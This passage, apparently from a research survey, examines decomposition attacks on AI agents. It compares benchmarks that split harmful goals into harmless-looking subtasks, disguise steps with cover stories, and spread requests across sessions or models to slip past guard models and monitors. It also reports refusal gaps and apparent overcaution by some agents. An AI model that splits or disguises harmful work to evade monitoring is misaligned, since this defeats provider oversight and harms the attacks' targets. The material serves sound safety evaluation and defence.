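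Using templates is an alternative that takes less work. *AgentHazard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) starts with workplace problems that have blanks in them, such as an unfinished file that an agent has to repair. Each problem is designed so that the only valid way to finish it would cause harm. A model filled in the blanks to produce more than 8,000 candidates. Trial runs, model judges and human reviewers then reduced these to 2,653, about ten times as many tasks as DecompBench has.

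Having more tasks does not bring a matching increase in variety. Ding and colleagues criticise template-based benchmarks for covering too narrow a range of everyday situations, and measured lower diversity in the meaning of their tasks. Filtering can also favour particular models. Feng and colleagues used Qwen3-Coder for the trial runs and discarded tasks that would not run, then reported a 73.6% attack success rate for Qwen3-Coder on the remaining tasks. Some of that success may come from removing tasks that Qwen3-Coder could not handle. DecompBench compromises between the two methods by combining 101 handwritten seeds with automatic filling, and its variety depends heavily on those seeds.

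A builder can also take the seeds from real events. *FragBench* (Mehta, Selvanayagam and colleagues, 2026) based its seeds on 24 reported campaigns and recorded which steps depended on which. The paper found automatic extraction from the reports too unreliable to replace manual work.

The closed environment is another limitation. DecompBench runs copies of services such as GitLab, a site for storing and sharing code, and the PostgreSQL database, so the attacks cannot reach real systems and the checkpoints can inspect the results. But the tasks depend on the files, accounts and tools in those copies, so a company with different software may face different risks. Kothamasu and colleagues also note that all the tasks are in English. STAC's environments are even simpler because they are simulations written in Python.

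Running the services is slow because the program has to reset all of them after each task, and two tasks running at once on the same machine would interfere with each other. In the first release, testing one model took about 15 hours with the single-prompt versions and 36 hours with the divided ones. Repeating the runs to measure how much of a result is due to chance would multiply that time.

The tasks are also unevenly spread across the categories of harm. In the first release, audit tampering made up 24.4% of them and financial crime 22.0%, while the other six categories made up between 6% and 13% each. If an agent completed 80% of the tasks in the two large categories and 40% in each of the others, its overall attack success rate would be about 59%, but an average that weighted every category equally would be 50%.

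In the revised results, no category consistently had the highest or lowest success rate across the seven agents tested, so the imbalance probably distorts comparisons between agents less than this example suggests. It is still a problem for anyone studying a single kind of harm, because a category with 6% of the 253 tasks would have only about 15, and one more success would raise its rate by nearly 7 points.

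## Checking that the steps are harmless alone and harmful together

A divided task can be a poor test even if its author chose the goal well. One step may give the goal away, or the steps may never add up to it. A sound test case has to meet four conditions:

1. The steps pursue the same goal as the original task.
2. Each step is harmless by itself.
3. The steps together complete the harm.
4. The tested model can carry out each step in the test environment.

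The table shows how an attempt to get the red crate into the locked room could fail each condition.

| Condition | Orders that fail it | How the result misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Same goal | Load everything in bay four onto a trolley and push it into the packing room | The robot obeys, but nobody asked it to break its rule |
| Harmless steps | One order mentions that the red crate is going to the locked room | The robot refuses that order, and looks safer than it would against a more careful attacker |
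| Complete harm | Find the red crate, unlock the door and clear the doorway, with no order to move the crate | The robot follows every order, and the test records a failed attack |
| Possible steps | Fetch a key that is not in the test warehouse | The attack fails for a reason unrelated to safety training |

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, write the second and third conditions formally. For a harmful goal h and requests q₁ to qₖ,

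q₁ ∪ … ∪ qₖ ⊨ h, but qᵢ ⊭ h for every i,

where ⊨ means "accomplishes". The second half of the formula is weaker than harmlessness. An order to smash the office window and take the key would not put the crate in the locked room, so it satisfies the formula, but the robot should still refuse it.

The check also depends on whether the tester judges the order or the action. The robot breaks its rule when it moves the crate into the locked room, however innocent the order sounded. So in a test of agents, at least one action has to be harmful, even if every order is worded harmlessly.

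### Who writes DecompBench's subtasks

Each node in the graph behind a DecompBench task describes a neutral operation without the files, accounts or values involved, and the agent does not receive these nodes as its subtasks. In the warehouse, a node might be "take an item to a room", which is harmless unless the item is the red crate and the room is the locked one. Kothamasu and colleagues found that filling in such details turns neutral operations into instructions that a safety filter readily refuses.

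They therefore have GPT-4o write the subtasks separately. It receives the task text and a description of the environment, which they assume a real attacker would have, but not the graph. It produces three to nine subtasks per task, six on average.

The decomposer also disguises the steps, using adapted versions of MT-AgentRisk's mapping and wrapping. One order might have the robot write the crate's number on a slip, and a later one might have it take the item listed on the slip to the locked room, so that no single order names both the crate and its destination.

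DecompBench's goals were designed to be divided, unlike MT-AgentRisk's, but in both benchmarks a model rewrites the goal and hides its purpose. Li and colleagues class mapping and wrapping as addition, which keeps the harmful task whole, rather than as decomposition. A high success rate on DecompBench could therefore come from the design of the tasks or from the disguise. Running DecompBench's decomposer on MT-AgentRisk's original tasks would help to separate these effects.

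The decomposer's freedom also makes the graph weaker evidence of realism than it first appears.

### Do the steps complete the harm?

DecompBench's checkpoints come from the original task, not from the subtasks. If the decomposer loses the goal, the attack fails the checkpoints and does not count as a success. A successful run is therefore evidence that the steps kept the goal, could be carried out and completed the harm.

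The two most successful agents, based on GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, each completed about 68% of the divided tasks, so at least that share should meet the three conditions if the checkpoints are accurate. Fixed rules alone decide about three-quarters of the checkpoints, and GPT-4o helps to judge the rest. On a sample of 150 of these, GPT-4o's verdicts matched a human author's 91% of the time.

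The failed runs are harder to interpret. Kothamasu and colleagues sorted them into eight causes, such as misusing a service, failing to find the target, or misreading a value from an earlier subtask. All eight are agent errors, but an agent may fail to find its target because the subtask pointed to the wrong place. A person could identify the faulty tasks by carrying out the subtasks by hand.

The steps in an older collection called DecomposedHarm do not always add up to harm. Its 582 harmful tasks, adapted from AgentHarm, consist of requests that people had checked. Pramod and colleagues had a model simulate an agent carrying out each task twice, once with unrelated harmless requests mixed in. Claude Opus 5 then read the 1,164 transcripts without being told the goal and found no concretely harmful action in 105 (9%). Under its instructions, writing an unsent draft did not count as harmful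 in itself, so some of the 105 may still contain harmful text.

### Three guard models and 1,522 subtasks

To check that DecompBench's subtasks are harmless alone, Kothamasu and colleagues ran all 1,522 through three guard models, which are classifiers that label text as safe or unsafe. None of these models was used to build the benchmark, and they received each subtask without its parent task or neighbouring subtasks. One human annotator also labelled a random sample of 150 subtasks.

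| Guard model | Subtasks labelled benign | Agreement with the annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 97.3% | 142 of 150 |
| Qwen3Guard | 96.5% | 148 of 150 |
| Granite Guardian 4.1 | 97.0% | 146 of 150 |

The remaining 3% matters because one suspicious step can expose a whole task. If each of a task's six subtasks had an independent 3% chance of being flagged, about 17% of tasks would contain at least one flagged step.

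A "safe" label can also mean that the guard model missed a harmful subtask. Suppose the model never raises a false alarm and flags 3% of the 1,522 subtasks. If it detects 80% of harmful subtasks, about 57 are harmful, but if it detects only 15%, about 304 are.

The human labels make the second possibility unlikely. If 304 subtasks were harmful, the sample of 150 would contain about 30 of them, and the guard model would miss about 25. An annotator who recognised those 25 would have disagreed with the guard model far more often than the two to eight times shown in the table, so the annotator evidently found few harmful steps too.

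The same agreement is poor evidence that the guard models can recognise a harmful step. Two labellers who each picked 97% of the items at random and marked them benign would agree about 94% of the time, and Llama Guard 4 agreed with the annotator 94.7% of the time. A random sample with so few harmful steps cannot test this ability, so the builders would need to add steps that people had already identified as harmful and count how many the guard models caught.

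### How much guard models miss

Feng and colleagues ran guard models on AgentHazard, first on the opening step of each task and then on all the steps together. Llama Guard 3 flagged 4.1% of the opening steps and 27.0% of the full sequences. The largest version of Qwen3Guard flagged 0.9% and 16.2%. Feng and colleagues concluded from the low rates on opening steps that individual steps look harmless. But the two models also missed 73% to 84% of the full sequences, which were all meant to be harmful, so their failure to flag a single step is weak evidence that the step is harmless.

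Some opening steps may not have been harmless in practice. When Feng and colleagues ran one model in three kinds of agent software, a judge rated 23% to 34% of the runs harmful after the first step alone. But the judge knew the attacker's objective and may have read more into the first step than an uninformed reader would.

Pramod and colleagues got much better results from Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard, two of the guard models used to check DecompBench. On simulated runs of DecomposedHarm, Llama Guard 4 flagged 83% of harmful runs and Qwen3Guard flagged 69%, with thresholds set to flag at most 10% of harmless runs. Pramod and colleagues gave the guard models the agent's replies and tool calls as well as the requests, whereas Feng and colleagues supplied only the task text. The two studies also used different thresholds. Neither error rate applies directly to DecompBench, where the guard models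 read one instruction at a time.

A classifier may raise few alarms because it is set to flag sparingly. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) used general-purpose models to classify groups of related sub-questions. One of them, Qwen3-14B, wrongly flagged only 32 of the harmless groups (about 3.5%) but missed 457 harmful ones.

Pramod and colleagues also tested more directly whether single steps reveal an attack. One of their monitors, a model that checks for harm, was given each of the agent's messages without the rest of the conversation. With false alarms again limited to 10% of harmless runs, it caught 78% of the harmful ones, compared with 96% for a monitor given the whole conversation. Most of the harmful runs therefore contained at least one message that looked suspicious by itself, although the requests came from a collection designed to avoid this.

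In 312 of 512 runs, Claude Opus 5 found a harmful action before the step where DecomposedHarm places the harm. Some of those actions may have come from the simulation rather than the requests, because the model that played the agent knew the attacker's goal and sometimes acted on it before the user had asked. The result therefore points to a possible problem with the method more than it measures how many requests were harmful.

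### What human labels can settle

People can check guard models' judgments, but they disagree too. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) collected human labels for 1,275 difficult prompts. The annotators agreed on which were harmful with a Cohen's kappa of 0.55, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Their labels matched an existing safety dataset's on only 72% of the prompts, and the disagreements were concentrated among adversarial prompts. DecompBench's subtasks may be easier to label, but a second annotator would show whether the first one's standard is shared.

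Annotators' knowledge matters as much as their number. For *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues* (2025), human raters who knew the attacker's objective from the start labelled every turn of 2,177 dialogues for attack intent and rated the severity of any they found. A rater who knows about the plan for the red crate may see intent in an order to unlock a door, while someone who reads only that order would see a routine job. Labels from informed raters are useful for training a monitor, but they cannot establish that a step looks harmless alone.

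Separating intent from content would make the labels more precise. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) defines intent as an attempt to cause or obtain harm, and content as harmful material in the conversation. It applies both labels to the whole conversation, because a response that looks harmless alone can be harmful given the earlier turns.

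*TRACE* (2026), a scoring scheme for adversarial conversations, includes two questions that suit divided tasks. The first is whether the turns together reveal a harmful direction that no single turn would suggest. The second is whether an ordinary, helpful answer to the current turn would have to contain seriously harmful material. In a well-divided task, the first answer should become yes as the conversation goes on, while the second stays no.

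For DecompBench, annotators could first label the subtasks one at a time, mixed with similar steps from harmless jobs, and then read the full sequence. If they could not tell the subtasks from the harmless jobs' steps individually but recognised the harm in the full sequence, the second and third conditions would both have much stronger support.

### Why refusals are not a substitute

A builder might also treat a step as harmless if strong models agree to do it. Many of the sub-questions in BSD fail this test. Brown and colleagues report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered only 42.0% of them and GPT-5 only 48.3%, although the decomposer was supposed to make them look harmless. Some refusals may have been overcautious.

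Concluding that a step is harmless because the model complied with it is circular, since the test is meant to find out whether the model will help with things it should refuse.

Kothamasu and colleagues make a related comparison of refusal rates on two benchmarks. GPT-5 mini refused 24.4% of MT-AgentRisk's multi-turn tasks but only 5.7% of DecompBench's divided tasks, and Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-Coder showed the same pattern. They suggest that DecompBench's steps may be more benign. However, DecompBench clears the conversation before each subtask, while MT-AgentRisk keeps it. An agent that cannot see the earlier subtasks has less reason to refuse the next one, so the rates could differ even if the steps in both benchmarks were equally harmless.

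## Whether the tested model sees the earlier steps

Tests of divided tasks use three arrangements, which the warehouse robot can illustrate. In the first, the robot gets an order to push a loaded trolley into the locked room and remembers loading the red crate onto it, so it knows that the order breaks its rule. In the second, it gets the same order, but someone has wiped its memory since it loaded the crate, so it knows only what it can see on the trolley. In the third, someone only asks it which key opens the room and then moves the crate without its help, so it never gets a chance to apply the rule.

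| Arrangement | What the tested model has at each step | In the warehouse | What joins the steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One conversation (MT-AgentRisk) | All the earlier messages, replies and tool results | The robot remembers the whole morning | The conversation and the environment |
| Separate sessions (DecompBench) | The current subtask, and whatever earlier subtasks left in the environment | The robot forgets each order, but the door stays unlocked and the trolley stays loaded | The environment |
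| Separate questions (BSD) | The current question | The robot answers questions about keys and doorways, and someone else moves the crate | The attacker |

Kothamasu and colleagues clear the history between subtasks to imitate an attacker who opens a different account for each subtask. This assumes all the accounts can reach the same files and services. An attacker who runs the agent software on their own computer can arrange that, but someone typing into several chat websites would have to copy the results from one to the next by hand, which is closer to asking separate questions.

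### Combining a strong model with a weak one

The separate-questions arrangement goes back to two papers from 2024. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) pointed out in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that many harmful tasks combine hard but harmless parts with easy but harmful ones. An attacker can give the hard parts to a strong model that refuses harmful requests, and the easy parts to a weak model that refuses nothing. In the warehouse, the large robot might work out how to get a heavy load through a narrow doorway, and a small robot with no rules would then use the plan to move the red crate.

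In their threat model, the attacker a makes a choice at each turn n:

(xₙ, mₙ) = a(M, τ, r).

The attacker sees τ, the record of all earlier prompts and outputs. It picks a model mₙ from M, the set of models it can use, and sends that model only the prompt xₙ, without τ. The attacker wins if the output passes the test r, which returns 1 for outputs the attacker wants.

Jones and colleagues tried this on 300 tasks that called for a working program with a deliberate security flaw, and used GPT-4 to judge the results. Claude 3 Opus completed none of them alone and Llama 2 70B completed about 3% at best, but together they completed 43%, the largest gain of any pair. Dividing the work without adding a second model made little difference, so the gain came from combining the two models. Mixtral, another weak model, improved only from 25% alone to 31% with Claude 3 Opus.

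All these models are long out of date, so the percentages are now of historical interest, but the threat model remains more relevant. Jones and colleagues concluded that even a perfectly aligned strong model could contribute to harm without producing a harmful output, because the attacker uses it exactly as its developer intended. They also argued that developers should keep testing a model after its release, since every new model from any company creates new combinations of models.

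### Measuring what the attacker learns

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, approached the problem through information. They distinguish two kinds of attacker. A security adversary wants the model to produce a forbidden output, so a judge can check each response by itself. An inferential adversary wants to find something out, and may succeed although every response is permissible. To measure this, they compare the attacker's confidence in the correct answer before and after the questions:

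leakage = p_after × log(p_after / p_before).

Suppose an attacker doesn't know which of four keys opens the locked room and gives each a 25% chance. After several harmless answers about the locks, the attacker is 81% sure of the right one. With natural logarithms, the leakage is 0.81 × log(0.81/0.25), or about 0.95. Multiplying by the final probability gives more weight to attackers who end up confident. A rise from 10% to 90% and a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% are both ninefold, but the first produces 100 times as much leakage.

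In the 2024 experiments, a small model split WMDP biology questions that a safety filter had flagged and sent the pieces to a larger model. The average leakage was 0.95 with Mistral 7B as the attacker, compared with 0.43 for PAIR, a jailbreak in which the attacker model keeps rewording the request. A leakage of 0.43 corresponds to a rise from 25% to about 55%. Strong models usually answer WMDP questions when asked directly, so the main obstacle was probably the filter rather than the larger model's own refusals.

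Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025), in the conference version of the same paper, also proved a limit on what a defence can achieve when the questions arrive in separate conversations. If no single answer leaks more than ε, k answers leak at most kε, plus a term for how the answers depend on one another. When that term is zero, limiting the total leak from 100 answers to 0.95 means each may leak only 0.0095. An attacker who starts at 25% could then rise to about 26% after one answer.

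Such an answer would be nearly useless to anyone else who wanted the same information. A second proof formalizes this, showing that a legitimate user can learn much from the protected model only if what they want to know differs enough from the harmful knowledge. A provider couldn't use the proof to calculate how much usefulness a real chatbot would lose, because that would require knowing what every possible attacker already believes. But the proof does show that better refusal training can't stop this kind of attack without making the model less useful to legitimate users.

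### Who is responsible for a failure

When the tested model has the whole conversation, a failure on a divided task can reasonably be attributed to it, because it has received every piece by the last turn and might have worked out the goal earlier. Pramod and colleagues allow for an agent that infers the goal from part of a divided task and starts carrying out the harm before the user has finished asking. Early steps are not always mistakes, so a fair test checks whether the model stopped once it had enough evidence. A robot that unlocks a door at nine o'clock has done nothing wrong if the first mention of the red crate comes at ten.

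Separate sessions are harder to judge because the environment can also contain evidence. For example, the disguised order may be to carry the item listed on a slip to the locked room. A robot that reads the slip, picks up the red crate and carries it through the door can recognise the violation without any memory of earlier sessions. If the order is instead to push in a covered trolley that the robot loaded in an earlier session, it cannot recognise the violation. DecompBench's attack success rate includes both kinds of failure. To separate them, a builder would have to review the successful attacks and record what the agent could see when it took the harmful step.

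When the questions are asked separately, the model often makes no mistake by answering them. Suppose 10,000 people a year ask the robot which key opens the locked room, and two of them plan to move the red crate. Refusing to answer would inconvenience those two, who could ask someone else, and would stop the other 9,998 from doing their jobs. Jones and colleagues give the example of a model whose only skill is explaining things well, for instance by summarising a server's logs. That skill could help an attacker's weak model make sense of a target, but it also helps developers find and fix bugs.

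When the tested model cannot see the earlier steps, the failure belongs to the provider's wider safeguards. The provider can notice that one user made related requests on different days, while the model that answered the last request could not. If the attacker spreads the requests across models from several companies, no single provider can see all of them.

When the possible harm is catastrophic, a provider may reasonably make an exception and refuse some questions even though most people ask them for ordinary reasons. This may already be happening in biology, where GPT-5 declined more than half of the BSD sub-questions. That figure isn't enough to judge the policy, because it doesn't include the researchers and students who received the same refusals.

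### Classifying users instead of messages

Brown and colleagues tested one such wider safeguard on the BSD questions. They first had classifiers judge prompts one at a time, then gave them a selection of prompts from the same user. They report the results as the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a classifier gives a randomly chosen harmful case a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

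For example, suppose two attackers get scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two ordinary visitors get 0.6 and 0.2. There are four ways to pair an attacker with a visitor. The attacker has the higher score in three of them, so the AUC is 0.75.

On single prompts, the guard model Llama Guard 3 had an AUC of 0.60 for divided questions and 0.71 for jailbreaks. Training it on a fifth of the test's prompts raised these to 0.76 and 0.89, so it was still worse at recognising a piece of a divided question than a jailbreak.

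For the user-level test, the defence scores every prompt a user has sent and keeps up to 30 of the most suspicious. A classifier then reads these together and labels the user harmful or benign. The AUC rose from 0.76 to 0.79 for the trained Llama Guard 3, which has 8 billion parameters, and from 0.71 to 0.86 for Llama 3 70B, a larger general-purpose model. Brown and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger model being better at using the material in its prompt. This is plausible because the classifier has to find a pattern across up to 30 messages, but the two models also differ in training, so comparing them cannot confirm it.

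An AUC of 0.86 is a clear improvement but far too low for automatic bans. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, a classifier with that AUC can catch about 78% of attackers while flagging about 22% of everyone else. Among a million users with 100 attackers, it would flag 78 attackers and roughly 220,000 innocent people. A provider could still use the scores to choose which accounts to review. Brown and colleagues also found that attackers who adapt to the defence can raise the false-alarm rate considerably.

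Brown and colleagues built each artificial user in this test from 10 to 400 prompts, and the benign users' prompts were pieces of WMDP questions. Real customers mostly ask about other topics and would be easier to recognize as benign, but a biologist with an unusual project might be harder. The method also relies on the provider being able to trace all of a person's sessions to one account. Brown and colleagues argue that changing accounts burdens an attacker with requirements such as new payment details, and may itself look unusual.

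### Counting the false alarms

A test of wider safeguards has to include legitimate users, because a monitor could catch every attack by flagging everyone. Two benchmarks from 2026 include such users in tests that span sessions. In related work, *Magnet* (2026) criticises existing multi-turn defences for discarding what they have learned when a session ends.

Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, built a test set in two versions, each with 54 scenarios. In each version, 26 scenarios contain an attack, 14 contain plainly legitimate work, and 14 contain legitimate work that resembles an attack. In the warehouse, the look-alikes might include an office move, with several people separately asking for keys, clearing doorways and loading trolleys. A written policy for each agent defines what counts as a violation. The two legitimate groups have separate false-alarm rates,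 so a low rate on the plainly legitimate work cannot hide a high rate on the look-alikes.

In the first version, a judge that read one session at a time flagged all 26 attacks, so it did not need to compare sessions. The second version includes 12 attacks that cannot be identified from any single session. In that version, the judge's detection rate fell by roughly half, and so did that of a monitor that received the messages from every session at once. This monitor missed attacks even though the complete record fitted easily within its input limit. Only a monitor that first picked out the 50 most telling fragments kept its detection rate in both versions.

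This result also makes it harder to judge models that keep their history, because a tested model may have every earlier step in its conversation and still overlook the one that matters. That is still the model's failure, but the remedy may be to improve how the model's reading material is selected rather than to train it to refuse more strictly. Azarafrooz presents the benchmark as a first, rough measurement. All the monitors used Claude models, and each legitimate group had only 14 scenarios, so one false alarm changes a group's false-alarm rate by 7 points.

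The other benchmark comes from a team that includes several of BSD's creators. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) hid cyberattacks in a simulation of a provider's traffic. A standard monitor, which reads one conversation at a time, caught nearly all the divided attacks that stayed within a single conversation, but only about 20% of those spread over several accounts. The two kinds of attack also differed in other ways, so the missing history may not explain the whole gap.

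Their alternative is a monitor that groups similar requests from different accounts as they arrive. When a group contains enough suspicious material, a language model reads the requests together and decides whether to block the latest one. About 99% of requests pass with almost no extra delay. In the table, a campaign is one complete attack, and it counts as caught if the monitor blocks any of its harmful requests. The last column gives the share of benign conversations in which the monitor refused at least one request.

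| Benign conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Benign conversations interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | One conversation | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | One conversation | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100 | One conversation | 85.0% | 9.01% |

Comparing accounts helps at both traffic levels. With 100 benign conversations for each attack conversation, it halves the number of interruptions needed to catch 85% of campaigns. That still leaves many interruptions, since a rate of 4.30% means about 1,170 interrupted conversations for 272 attack conversations and 27,200 benign ones. Attackers are probably much rarer than one in a hundred on a real service, and Brown, Bhargav and colleagues found that the advantage of comparing accounts shrinks as benign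 traffic grows. They drew the benign conversations from records of coding agents and web assistants, and did not give a separate false-alarm rate for legitimate work that resembles an attack. Security staff who test their own company's systems would probably set off more alarms than the average user.

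## What the gap between single-prompt and multi-turn results shows

Monitors that compare sessions are worth building only if models that refuse a harmful task stated whole will help with it when it is split up. Test builders check this by running the same tasks both ways. The gap in results is often large, but part of it can come from other differences between the two versions, such as clearer instructions, milder wording or more attempts.

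### Seven agents on DecompBench

Kothamasu and colleagues ran seven agents on all 253 DecompBench tasks, both as single prompts and as separate subtasks. The table gives the results in percent. The last column is the share of divided tasks that the agent neither refused nor completed. The figures for Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-Coder are averages of three runs, and the others come from one run each.

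| Model | Refusals, single prompt | Refusals, divided | Success, single prompt | Success, divided | Neither, divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4 | 14.6 | 0 | 42.7 | 42.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.7 | 16.6 | 0 | 48.2 | 35.2 |
| GPT-5 | 92.9 | 9.1 | 0 | 64.4 | 26.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4 | 6.2 | 0 | 68.1 | 25.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7 | 5.5 | 2.8 | 53.0 | 41.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 88.3 | 5.7 | 0 | 68.3 | 26.1 |
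| Qwen3-Coder | 23.9 | 1.8 | 15.7 | 32.0 | 66.1 |

Six of the seven agents refused at least 88% of the single prompts but no more than 17% of the divided tasks. Claude Opus 5's refusal rate fell from 96.4% to 14.6%, and its success rate rose from 0% to 42.7%. These changes are too large to be due to chance, but the 5.5-point difference between Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on divided tasks could be, since each agent ran only once.

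Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol completed fewer divided tasks than the smaller models from the same companies, and refusals explain only part of the difference. Claude Opus 5's success rate was 25 points below Claude Haiku 4.5's, but its refusal rate was only 8 points higher. The other 17 points come from tasks it attempted and failed. After reading some of the runs, Kothamasu and colleagues blamed these failures on "overthinking". If the overthinking was about whether the work was legitimate, some of these failures were due to caution, because an agent that stalls without openly declining is counted as a capability failure.

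### When the steps come with a plan

Fewer refusals cannot explain the whole rise in success. In each run, GPT-5 mini completed none of the roughly 30 single prompts it did not refuse. Yet it completed 68% of the tasks after GPT-4o divided them.

The gap probably arises because the subtasks supply a plan, which the single prompt leaves out. For example, a robot whose first order is to fetch the key from the office doesn't have to work out that it needs a key.

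Qwen3-Coder's results allow a rough estimate of the two effects, because it attempted most of the tasks in both versions. No agent both refused a DecompBench task and fully completed it, so

success rate = (1 − refusal rate) × completion rate,

where the completion rate is the share of unrefused tasks that the agent finishes. For Qwen3-Coder, this share rose from about 21% to 33%. If only its refusal rate had changed, its success rate would have risen from 15.7% to about 20%, a gain of roughly 5 points. Changing the completion rate first and the refusal rate second credits refusals with about 7 points. Either way, fewer refusals explain less than half of the 16-point rise, provided that the tasks Qwen3-Coder refused were about as hard as those it attempted.

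GLM-5.3 shows the same pattern on a smaller sample. Of the tasks it did not refuse, it completed 27% (about 7 of 26) in the single-prompt version and 56% in the divided version.

Harmless versions of the same tasks would give a cleaner measure of how much the step-by-step plan helps. If an agent completed 30% of the harmless tasks from a single message and 70% in steps, the plan would have added 40 points for reasons unrelated to safety training. Brown and colleagues found that splitting multiple-choice questions into steps lowered accuracy, but in their setup a weak model had to assemble the final answer.

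The full rise in success from single-prompt to multi-turn tests matters for estimating risk, because an attacker benefits from a good plan as much as from the model not refusing. The fall in refusals more directly measures how far dividing a task weakens safety training.

### The same agents on borrowed tasks

Kothamasu and colleagues also ran three of their agents on all 365 tasks in MT-AgentRisk, once in each version, to compare designed tasks with borrowed ones. The table shows these results beside those from DecompBench, in percent.

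| Model | Benchmark | Refusals, single prompt | Refusals, multi-turn or divided | Success, single prompt | Success, multi-turn or divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | MT-AgentRisk | 46.0 | 24.4 | 32.6 | 48.5 |
| | DecompBench | 88.3 | 5.7 | 0 | 68.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | MT-AgentRisk | 54.5 | 19.5 | 31.8 | 44.7 |
| | DecompBench | 90.4 | 6.2 | 0 | 68.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder | MT-AgentRisk | 20.3 | 7.4 | 29.6 | 50.7 |
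| | DecompBench | 23.9 | 1.8 | 15.7 | 32.0 |

Claude Haiku 4.5's refusal rate fell by 35 points on the borrowed tasks and by 84 on the designed ones, and its success rate rose by 13 and 68 points respectively. Qwen3-Coder's success rate, however, rose more on the borrowed tasks (21 points) than on the designed ones (16 points).

The contrast is partly due to the different starting points, since a refusal rate of 54.5% cannot fall by 84 points. But DecompBench's subtasks still seem to avoid refusals better when measured by the share of refusals eliminated, which adjusts for the starting points. On DecompBench, dividing the tasks eliminated 92% to 94% of refusals for all three models. On MT-AgentRisk, the transformation eliminated 64% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-Coder and 47% for GPT-5 mini.

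Kothamasu and colleagues suggest that the credit may belong to designing tasks for division. But the two benchmarks differ in several other ways:

- **Tasks.** The goals, services and difficulty are different.
- **Decomposer.** Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote MT-AgentRisk's sequences, which average about three turns. GPT-4o wrote DecompBench's subtasks, which average six, and its instructions call for disguised steps with neutral ones between them.
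- **History.** MT-AgentRisk normally keeps the conversation, so its agents may have had more chances to notice where the requests were heading.
- **Scoring.** MT-AgentRisk relies on a model's reading of the run, while DecompBench requires every checkpoint to pass.

The wording of DecompBench's single prompts may also raise the starting refusal rate. GPT-4o is told to begin each one with a verb, name the harmful act directly, and leave out any backstory or motive. When it divides a task, it is told to include an ordinary business reason in the first subtask. In the warehouse, the single order might begin "Smuggle the red crate", while the divided version opens by mentioning a stock audit. The robot might refuse the first because of the word "smuggle" and accept the second because audits are routine.

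An attacker could also use the audit cover story in a single message. If that alone lowered the refusal rate from 90% to 60%, then 30 points of the apparent effect of splitting the task across turns would come from the cover story.

### What two success rates need in common

Medical trials have a similar problem, as Chouldechova and colleagues explain. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, compared with 40% on the standard one. With enough patients, doctors can check whether the difference is due to chance. But if the 65% were a two-year survival rate, the comparison would be unfair however many patients were in the trial.

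Chouldechova and colleagues say that comparing attack success rates requires conceptual coherence (the underlying quantities are worth comparing) and measurement validity (each test measures its own quantity accurately). A narrow confidence interval (the range of values consistent with the data) doesn't establish either, because it accounts for sampling uncertainty but not for a lenient judge or a mismatched set of tasks.

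Whether a comparison is valid depends on the claim it is meant to support. DecompBench uses the same goals and checkpoints in both versions, so it supports the claim that an attacker with a good decomposer achieves more than one who asks for the harmful task directly. It does not isolate the effect of spreading a request over turns, because the divided version also adds a plan, a cover story and fresh sessions. A claim about the value of designed tasks requires matching even more conditions, because it compares two benchmarks with different goals and scoring.

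The single-prompt and multi-turn tests also need the same number of attempts, because retries can make the multi-turn attack look stronger even if the extra turns have no effect.

A judge can be less accurate on one version of a test than on the other, which can create a false gap between their results. If a robot completed half of its forbidden tasks in both versions, but the judge missed one in ten successes in the single-prompt version and none in the multi-turn version, the measured rates would be 45% and 50%. Checking the judge on a sample that mixes both versions might not reveal this problem, so a builder needs to measure the judge's errors in each version separately.

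The same tasks can give very different success rates in different studies. Qwen3-Coder's success rate on MT-AgentRisk rose from 55.1% to 78.1% in the original study by Li and colleagues, and from 29.6% to 50.7% in the rerun. The rises were similar, at 23 and 21 points, but the rates differed by more than 25 points between the studies. The studies may have differed in model size and other settings. In this case, the rise within each study was a better basis for comparison than the rates.

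### An experiment that would separate the causes

A crossed experiment would run every combination of the factors that now vary together. Each benchmark's decomposer would divide all the tasks from both benchmarks. Each resulting sequence would run once with the conversation kept and once with it cleared, for eight conditions in total. The agent, the number of attempts and the scoring method would stay the same.

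The made-up success rates below show why the missing combinations matter. They are for runs that keep the conversation, and the single-prompt success rate is 30% for both sets of tasks.

| | MT-AgentRisk's decomposer | DecompBench's decomposer |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowed tasks | 45% | 65% |
| Designed tasks | 50% | 70% |

Here, changing the decomposer adds 20 points for either set of tasks, and designing the tasks adds only 5. Researchers who ran only the usual pairings would compare 45% with 70% and might credit all 25 points to task design. In real results, design might also help only with a particular decomposer, in which case the difference between the rows would be larger in one column than in the other.

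Comparing runs that keep the conversation history with runs that clear it would show whether agents use the history to recognise an attack. Some borrowed sequences might stop working without the history, for example if an early message gives a red crate a new name that is recorded only in the conversation. The tester would have to store such information where the agent could still find it, or exclude those tasks.

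Each task should have three single-prompt versions, one worded bluntly, one worded neutrally, and one with the same cover story as the multi-turn version. If models already rarely refuse the single prompt with the cover story, a low refusal rate in the multi-turn test should not be attributed to dividing the task across turns.

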